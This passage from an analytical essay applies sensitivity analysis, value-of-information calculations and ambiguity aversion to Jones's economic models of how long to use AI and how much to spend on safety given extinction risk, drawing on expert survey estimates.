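Putting a quarter of the probability in each of the intervals 0–1%, 1–10%, 10–25% and 25–75%, spread evenly within each, gives a rough version of the survey's distribution. Its mean is 18.4%, close to the reported one, and its squared coefficient of variation is 1.27. Using this distribution for δ0 gives a first-order index of 0.56 and a total index of 0.81, the same to two decimals as in the log-uniform example. However, mean willingness to pay rises from 0.61 years' GDP with Jones's original range to about 11 years' GDP. The survey therefore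 supports a higher rank for δ0 than Jones's uniform distributions do, even if its estimates are too high or too low overall.

There are good reasons not to use these answers directly as values of δ0. Jones defines δ0 as the risk of extinction within one period of 5 to 20 years if nobody spends anything on mitigation. The survey question has no deadline and includes disempowerment, both of which raise the answers. But respondents who expect safety work to succeed will have given lower answers. The spread of answers also measures disagreement between people, which equals one person's uncertainty only if that person thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right.

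About 10% of the researchers invited to take the survey replied, and according to Portfolio it probably underrepresents those at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Lashkari lists probability compression, the availability heuristic, overconfidence and framing as possible biases in the previous round, and quotes critics who think the questions lean towards existential risk.

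Estimates from elsewhere do little to narrow the range:

- IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute that put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%.
- Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that the head of a safety team at Anthropic sees a chance above 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade. This is closer to Jones's definition than the survey question is, and it already exceeds the higher of his two ceilings.
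- *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no time limit, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, on condition that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Two recent studies of AI risk add little. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, and the experts gave 18 of those risks a chance above 10% of a catastrophe by 2030. But in that study a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their agreement with the researchers' median is weak evidence, since such models learn from text that discusses these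 estimates.

The AI Impacts survey also bears on T, the number of years until the risk strikes. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, 18 years after the survey. In the 2016 survey, the wait was 45 years. For the automation of every occupation, respondents gave even odds by 2098. Jones's range of 5 to 20 years includes the 18-year wait but not the wait until 2098.

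Someone who finds none of this good enough to support a probability distribution could instead assume ambiguity aversion, a possibility Lashkari raises. The planner then considers a set of possible probabilities and picks the action whose worst-case result is best. In Jones's spending model, the worst case is always the highest δ0 in the set, so only that ceiling matters. With the other inputs at their baselines, a ceiling of 2% leads to spending of 23.2% of GDP, and a ceiling of 10% leads to 39.5%. This avoids choosing a distribution's shape, but it makes the answer depend entirely on the upper end of the range, where people disagree most.

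### Evidence on growth

The ranges for the growth boost are less well supported. Jones notes that in a standard model, where growth depends on the number of researchers, reaching his figure of 10% a year would require that number to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. He assigns no probability to that figure, and Growiec and Prettner assign none to the values in their grid, which runs from 5% to 40%.

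The assumed range can reverse a ranking. In the eight runs of Jones's simple model, the growth boost was 5% or 10%, and it affected the best number of years much less than the hazard did. Replacing 10% with 40%, the top of Growiec and Prettner's range, reverses that ranking.

| Index for years of use | g is 5% or 10% | g is 5% or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, γ | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| First-order, δ | 0.27 | 0.15 |
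| First-order, g | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Total, δ | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Total, g | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Curvature still ranks first, but growth now matters about as much as the hazard. The hazard's share fell only because another input became more uncertain. The advice to study the hazard before the growth boost therefore depends on the belief that AI could at most double a growth rate of 5%.

### When growth and risk rise together

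So far the inputs have varied independently, although Jones expects high growth and high risk to go together. He does not quantify the connection.

In the four runs with log utility, the best number of years is 80 (low growth, low hazard), 0 (low growth, high hazard), 140 (high growth, low hazard) and 40 (high growth, high hazard). If growth and hazard are independent, each run has a probability of 1/4. If they are positively correlated, the probabilities could instead be 3/8 for both low, 3/8 for both high, and 1/8 for each of the two mixed cases.

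| Measure | Independent | Rising together |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index of δ | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| First-order index of g | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Total index of δ | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Total index of g | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Shapley effect of δ | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Shapley effect of g | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The first-order index of growth falls almost to zero. High growth would lengthen the best run, but it now usually comes with a high hazard, which shortens it. The best run averages 60 years when growth is low and 65 when it is high, so someone who learned only the growth boost would learn almost nothing about its length. Fixing growth at one value would still be wrong, because once the hazard is known, growth accounts for all the remaining uncertainty, which is 32% of the variance.

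The first-order indices now add to 0.69. If the inputs were independent, the remaining 31% of the variance would come from interaction between them. Here almost all of it comes from the correlation, since the model and its four answers are unchanged and interaction was under 1% before. The decomposition loses its meaning because part of the variance comes from the inputs moving together, and no unique rule assigns that part to one of them.

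Other outputs are even more sensitive to the assumed distributions. If growth and hazard always rose in proportion, the ratio g/δ would be 10 in every run. Society would then always start using the AI, so that decision would have no variance, and the accepted risk would depend only on curvature.

The usual method of calculating the indices also fails when the growth boost and the hazard are dependent, because its hybrid rows combine the boost from one possible world with the hazard from another as if the two were unrelated. Kozlova and Yeomans note that the standard estimators cannot process dependent data, and cite newer ones that work directly from existing runs. The newer estimators solve the computational problem, but the meaning of the indices remains ambiguous.

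### Groups and Shapley effects

The simplest remedy is to treat dependent inputs as one. If growth and hazard depend on each other but the pair is independent of curvature, γ, the variance again divides in only one way. With the correlated probabilities above and γ equally likely to be 1 or 2, curvature explains 50% of the variance in years of use, the growth–hazard pair 29%, and the interaction between curvature and the pair 21%. Grouping also saves model runs, because the analyst swaps the whole pair at once, but the analyst can't tell from the result whether to study growth or the hazard.

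Redefining the inputs is sometimes an easier way to handle dependence between them. An analyst who thinks that growth g and the extinction hazard δ rise roughly in proportion could draw g and the ratio g/δ independently, then calculate δ from them. Each sensitivity index then refers to a single independent input, though people have less practice estimating that ratio than estimating a risk.

Shapley effects keep the inputs separate. When we learn the inputs one at a time, each adds to the variance explained by an amount that depends on the order. The Shapley effect averages that amount over all possible orders. With two inputs there are only two orders, so each effect is the average of the first-order and total indices. In the correlated example, this is (0.68 + 1.00)/2 = 0.84 for the hazard and 0.16 for growth. The effects are never negative and always add to 1.

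Shapley effects take a lot of computation. The analyst needs the share of variance explained by every subset of the inputs except the empty set and the full set, which means 30 subsets for the five inputs that Jones samples and 254 for eight. For each subset, the analyst must also sample the remaining inputs from their distribution given the ones already known, which requires a complete joint distribution. According to Friedl and colleagues, Shapley effects, like Sobol indices, typically take thousands of model solutions or more. Jones's equations can be solved fast enough for this, but a joint distribution of growth and extinction risk would be largely guesswork.

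Shapley effects can also be large for an input that has no influence on the output. Suppose the output depends only on the hazard, and a second input, which the model never uses, always moves exactly with the hazard. Each would receive a Shapley effect of one half. A policy that changes an input with a large Shapley effect might therefore achieve nothing.

### Separate indices for each curvature

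Curvature and the discount rate raise a different difficulty, because the disagreement about them is partly about values. A distribution that gives γ = 1 and γ = 2 equal weight describes nobody's preferences, and no measurement will settle how much weight future people deserve. An analyst can instead fix such an input at each disputed value and report a separate set of indices for the other inputs. In the original eight runs, the hazard has a larger index than the growth boost at both values of γ (0.76 to 0.23 at γ = 1 and 0.83 to 0.14 at γ = 2), so people who disagree about curvature could still agree on what to study. They would no longer agree under the wider range for growth, where g is 5% or 40%, because growth leads slightly at γ = 1 (0.52 to 0.47) while the hazard leads at γ = 2 (0.67 to 0.01, with most of the rest due to interaction). Separate indices don't measure how much of the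 overall spread comes from curvature itself, so the analyst should also report the mean output for each set.

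## Is variance the right measure for choosing a policy or deciding what to study?

An input can account for most of an output's variance without changing what anyone should do. Suppose that in Jones's model of AI use the growth boost is 10%, utility is logarithmic, and the hazard is either 0.2% or 1% a year. The best period of use is then 440 years at the lower hazard and 40 years at the higher one, so the hazard accounts for all of the variance in that period. But a government that is only deciding whether to switch the AI on this year, and can switch it off later, should switch it on in either case.

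An input that explains a small share of the variance can also reverse the decision. In the earlier example with welfare as the output, the discount rate explained 85% of the variance but did not affect any choice. The inputs that could change the choice were all among those that together explained 12%.

Someone who has to choose a policy needs to know how much better the choice would be if they learned an input first. Decision analysts call this the expected value of information. For an input Xi, an action a and welfare U, it is

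E[max over a of E(U | a, Xi)] − max over a of E(U | a).

In the first term, the decision-maker learns Xi before picking the best action, and the outer average is over the possible values of Xi. In the second, they pick one action without learning Xi. The difference is never negative, because they can always ignore what they learn, and it is zero if the same action is best for every value of Xi.

### Learning the hazard before choosing

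Suppose the growth boost is 10% and the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 2% a year. The calculations here and in the rest of the section are new and use the published formulas.

If society doesn't know the hazard, it has to pick one length of use, T, for both cases. Its chance of surviving is the average of exp(−0.01T) and exp(−0.02T). Under log utility, a year of life after T years of use has a utility of 6 + 0.1T, so expected utility is

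W(T) = ½ · [exp(−0.01T) + exp(−0.02T)] · (6 + 0.1T).

This peaks at about 7.5 years, where the chance of survival is 0.894 and utility is 6.75. Their product is 6.04, barely more than the 6 society gets by never using the AI.

If society learns the hazard before choosing, it picks the 40-year run when the hazard is 1%, for an expected utility of 6.70, and never starts when the hazard is 2%, for an expected utility of 6. These average 6.35, a gain of about 5% over the uninformed choice. For γ = 2, the last factor of the formula becomes 7 − exp(−0.1T), and the same steps give the right-hand column below.

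| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best run if the hazard is unknown | 7.5 years | 0.9 years |
| Expected utility if the hazard is unknown | 6.036 | 6.005 |
| Best run if the hazard is known to be 1% | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| Best run if the hazard is known to be 2% | 0 years | 0 years |
| Expected utility if society learns the hazard first | 6.352 | 6.041 |
| Gain from learning it | 5.2% | 0.6% |

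The hazard is the only uncertain input, so its Sobol index for years of use is 1 in both columns. But learning the hazard is worth almost nine times as much under log utility, because at γ = 2 even a society that knows the hazard is 1% gains little from the AI and so loses little by choosing badly. The value of research on the hazard therefore depends on the curvature of utility, which research on AI cannot measure.

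The percentages look small because utility includes the whole value of being alive. Society would accept a permanent consumption cut of up to 32% under log utility, or 4.4% at γ = 2, to learn the hazard before choosing.

### Why the average answer is not a policy

The first-order index measures the value of information for an analyst who has to estimate the output and whose penalty is the squared error. The best estimate is the mean, and the expected penalty is the variance. Learning Xi reduces the expected penalty by Var[E(Y | Xi)], which is the numerator of the index. Variance is therefore the right measure for someone who wants an accurate estimate of the output and considers overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally bad.

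Welfare does not penalise errors in this way. In the example with log utility, the best run lengths are 40 years and zero, which average 20. Running the AI for 20 years would give an expected utility of 5.96, which is worse than never using it. At γ = 2 the best run lengths average 2.3 years, and running the AI for that long is also slightly worse than never using it.

The mean of a simulation has the same weakness. Jones's figure of 8.1% of GDP averages what society should spend on safety in each draw if it knew all five inputs. A society that knows only their distributions has to pick one share s, at which the cost of spending a little more equals the expected benefit:

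(1 − s)^(−2) = E[α · w · exp(−αs)].

Using his formula unchanged and averaging over all five inputs gives about 10.6% of GDP. Society loses only the consumption it gave up when spending achieves nothing, but it loses more by spending too little when the risk is large and safety work is effective. The best single spending level is therefore higher than the mean across draws, even though the best level is zero in a third of them.

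In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, attributes the 8% to Jones's baseline calibration, but that calibration gives 15.8%.

Ranking the inputs by the value of learning them also changes the order. The next table keeps the period at ten years. The right-hand column is in units of utility, and giving up 1% of GDP lowers utility by about 0.01.

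| Input | First-order index for whether to spend | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, δ0 | 0.19 | 0.025 |
| Removable share, φ | 0.19 | 0.025 |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.30 | 0.018 |

The effectiveness ξ explains the most variance in whether society should spend anything, but learning δ0 or φ is worth more once society also chooses how much to spend. If society learns none of them, its best choice is to spend 11.9% of GDP. If it knew only ξ, the best level would be between 7% and 16% for any value of ξ from 0.2 to 0.99, so 11.9% is at most about five percentage points off. If it knew only δ0, the best level would range from zero to 19%. Learning the value of life would be worth only 0.005. None of these figures accounts for the cost of the research or the chance that it fails.

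### Comparing draws with and without spending

Monte Carlo filtering starts from a question with two possible answers, such as whether society should spend anything. As Kozlova and Yeomans describe it, the analyst runs an ordinary simulation, sorts the draws into two groups by their output, and compares the distribution of each input between the groups. If an input's distribution differs clearly, the input is influential. A common test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

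With the value of life and the period at their baselines, integrating Jones's condition for zero spending gives the results that filtering would approach with many draws:

| Input | Below the middle of its range, zero spending | Below the middle of its range, positive spending | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ0 | 71% | 40% | 0.34 |
| φ | 71% | 40% | 0.34 |
| ξ | 79% | 37% | 0.46 |

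The ranking agrees with the first-order indices for whether to spend. Jones could compute the ranking from his existing 10 million draws without solving the model again. With so many draws, however, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so the size of the distance matters more than the test result.

Filtering can miss an input that matters only in combination with another. If spending were zero whenever exactly one of two inputs was high, each input would have the same distribution in the zero-spending and positive-spending groups, even though the two together would determine whether spending was zero. The method also depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses. If the cutoff is zero, a draw with spending of 0.1% of GDP counts the same as one with 20%.

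### Measures that ignore the size of the change

The best known of the moment-independent measures is Borgonovo's delta, from 2007, which has nothing to do with the hazard δ. It compares the density of the output, f(y), with its density once an input is known:

delta = ½ · E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xi)| dy].

The integral is the area between the two curves, and the expectation averages it over the values the input may take. The result is 0 if learning the input would never change the distribution, and it cannot exceed 1. If the output can take only a few separate values, sums of probabilities replace the integral.

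The six cells of Jones's table for AI use show how delta differs from variance. With equal weights, the best run lasts zero years with probability 1/2, and 40, 4.5 or 2.4 years with probability 1/6 each. Learning that the hazard is 2% makes zero certain, and learning that it is 1% rules zero out. Either result moves half of the probability, so delta is 0.50 for the hazard. Learning the curvature leaves the chance of zero at 50% and rules out two of the other three values. That moves a third of the probability, so delta is 0.33 for the curvature.

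Variance reversed the ranking of the two inputs, with first-order indices of 0.35 for curvature and 0.29 for the hazard. Curvature ranks first because of the 40-year run, whose answer is so far from the others that it dominates the variance. Delta doesn't depend on that distance, so it would be the same if the run had given 5 or 500 years instead of 40.

This insensitivity is useful when the output has heavy tails, and delta also stays the same if the analyst measures the logarithm of consumption instead of years. It is a drawback for choosing a policy, because a government cares whether the AI should run for 5 years or 500.

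### The form of the model

All these measures, including the value of information, take the model's equations as given. Lashkari writes both of Jones's models as a single problem, in which society picks an action that affects the probability of catastrophe and the utility of each outcome. He then questions each part of it. For instance, an existential catastrophe might not kill anyone if AI caused mass unemployment or concentrated political power, and then utility would not fall to zero. He also asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual, as Jones's welfare function assumes.

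The timing of the catastrophe also matters. In Growiec and Prettner's model, with γ = 1.5, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would tolerate only a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction, but a 1.24% risk that an initially safe AI cannot correct its goals and causes extinction after 50 years. An analyst whose model includes only one of these risks would miss this fourfold difference, however widely they varied curvature and growth.

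### The actions a model leaves out

The value of information depends on what society can do with it. Jones considers two choices, how long to run the AI and how much to spend on safety. Lashkari doubts that they are separate, since most published proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. He sketches a model in which society makes both choices in every period and learns about the danger as it goes.

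Adding just one action, waiting, to Jones's simple model restores the influence of the discount rate. Suppose society could learn the hazard by waiting D years, with utility at 6 in the meantime and no other risks. Under log utility, the informed choice is worth 0.352 more than never using the AI, and the uninformed choice 0.036 more. Waiting is better as long as

exp(−ρD) · 0.352 > 0.036.

Society should be willing to wait up to 76 years at a discount rate of 3%, and up to 228 years at 1%. At γ = 2 the limits are almost the same, 74 and 221 years, although the gain is much smaller. The limits are long because the uninformed choice is hardly better than doing nothing. Economic growth during the wait would strengthen the case for waiting, and a chance that the research fails would weaken it.

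Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, let society adopt a technology gradually while it learns. Each sector of their economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and if that disaster happens while a sector is using it, the sector may be unable to switch back. Society starts with a belief μ that a disaster will come at some point. Every year without one lowers that belief, at the rate

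dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ),

where λ is the yearly arrival rate of the disaster if there is going to be one. In their example μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05. By this equation, μ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40.

They assume that the old technology grows at 2% a year, the discount rate is 4% and the chance of being unable to switch back is one half. Damages from a disaster are one to five times a sector's output and rise as the technology improves. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, but almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

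Their formulas imply that the faster technology should begin to spread sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but should take longer to reach every sector. At first, faster growth mainly makes the technology more attractive, but later it mainly increases the irreversible damage, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In Jones's simple model, a higher growth boost can only make starting more attractive, so one cannot tell from the growth boost's index there that the effect would change direction if adoption were gradual and damages grew with capability.

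But the two models describe different dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman assume risk neutrality, so the curvature of utility plays no role, and their economy continues after a disaster. Growth in their model must also stay below the discount rate to keep welfare finite, so Jones's 10% growth would require a discount rate above 10%. They assume that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology, though they acknowledge that early adoption might increase the risk or speed up learning.

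Other actions concern private firms, which Jones leaves out of his models. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt too fast when they bear only part of the damage. Temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors can then be better than letting firms choose freely. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that in many scenarios making developers liable for harm works better than advance restrictions. Extinction is unlikely to be one of those scenarios, because nobody would be left to claim compensation.

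### Probabilities that may not exist

*Dynamic Programming* (2024) defines Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, as uncertainty in which the distribution of outcomes is itself unknown. Variance shares, delta and the expected value of information cannot be calculated without a distribution. A planner who lacks one could follow the worst-case rule that Lashkari raises, as in the earlier spending example.

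In the example with a hazard of 1% or 2%, this planner would assume 2% and never use the AI, whatever the curvature. *Certified Decisions* (2025) concludes more generally that someone who cares only about the worst case and faces enough ambiguity always takes the safe action. The planner would also see no value in learning the hazard, because the worst finding would be 2%, which leaves utility at 6, the same as never using the AI.

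*Certified Decisions* also considers a compromise, a weighted average of the expected result under a chosen distribution and the worst-case result. If the planner gives the two hazards equal probability, the AI is worth starting only if the extra weight on the worst case is below one third. This limit is the same for every γ, because curvature doesn't affect the decision to start in this model. The compromise lets the analyst calculate a value of information again, but someone has to choose the weight.

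Leigh accepts that Knightian uncertainty makes expected values harder to use, but he would keep cost–benefit analysis because it makes people consider how large the loss could be. He also argues that uncertainty about a terminal risk is a reason to give more weight to prevention, since humanity could not learn from the failure and try again. This supports caution about irreversible steps but does not determine how much to spend. If nobody knows whether safety work is effective, the worst case is that it achieves nothing, so a planner who judges policies by their worst case would spend nothing on it.

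### Can an analyst sample the structure too?

An analyst can treat a disputed assumption as another input by adding a switch that selects one of two versions of the model. The simulation draws the switch's value at random along with the other inputs. The switch's sensitivity index is then the share of variance that comes from the choice of model.

For example, Jones's simple model has no growth without AI, while his second model has 2% a year. This example uses the cut-off risk for a singularity that leaves mortality unchanged, with an effective discount rate of 2% and γ equal to 2 or 3.

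| | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No growth without AI | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| 2% growth without AI | 7.1% | 2.6% |

With equal weights, the switch explains 54% of the variance, curvature 45% and their interaction about 1%. An analyst who varied only the numbers within one version would have missed more than half of that variance.

The method works when the alternatives are specific, produce the same output and are all credible. The last condition fails in this example, because Jones left ordinary growth out of the simple model only to keep it simple, and nobody gives the assumption of no ordinary growth a 50% chance of being true. The right response to the 54% is to use the version with growth, since averaging the two would treat a simplification as uncertainty about the world.

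Sampling is harder to apply across models by different economists. Jones's output is a number of years and Acemoglu and Lensman's is a share of sectors, so a single variance cannot cover both. An analyst also usually shouldn't sample the set of actions. If waiting is possible, a planner should compare it with the alternatives, and a random switch that removes it from half of the draws would only obscure which choice is better. A switch makes sense only if the analyst is unsure whether the action is feasible, for instance because a pause would require several governments to agree.

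Also, the analyst can only sample models that someone has written down. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that a probability measure requires events that people can describe and tell apart, but nobody has yet imagined some of the harms from advanced AI. An analyst could add an "other" category and give it a probability, but would still have no equation for calculating what society should do if such a harm occurred.
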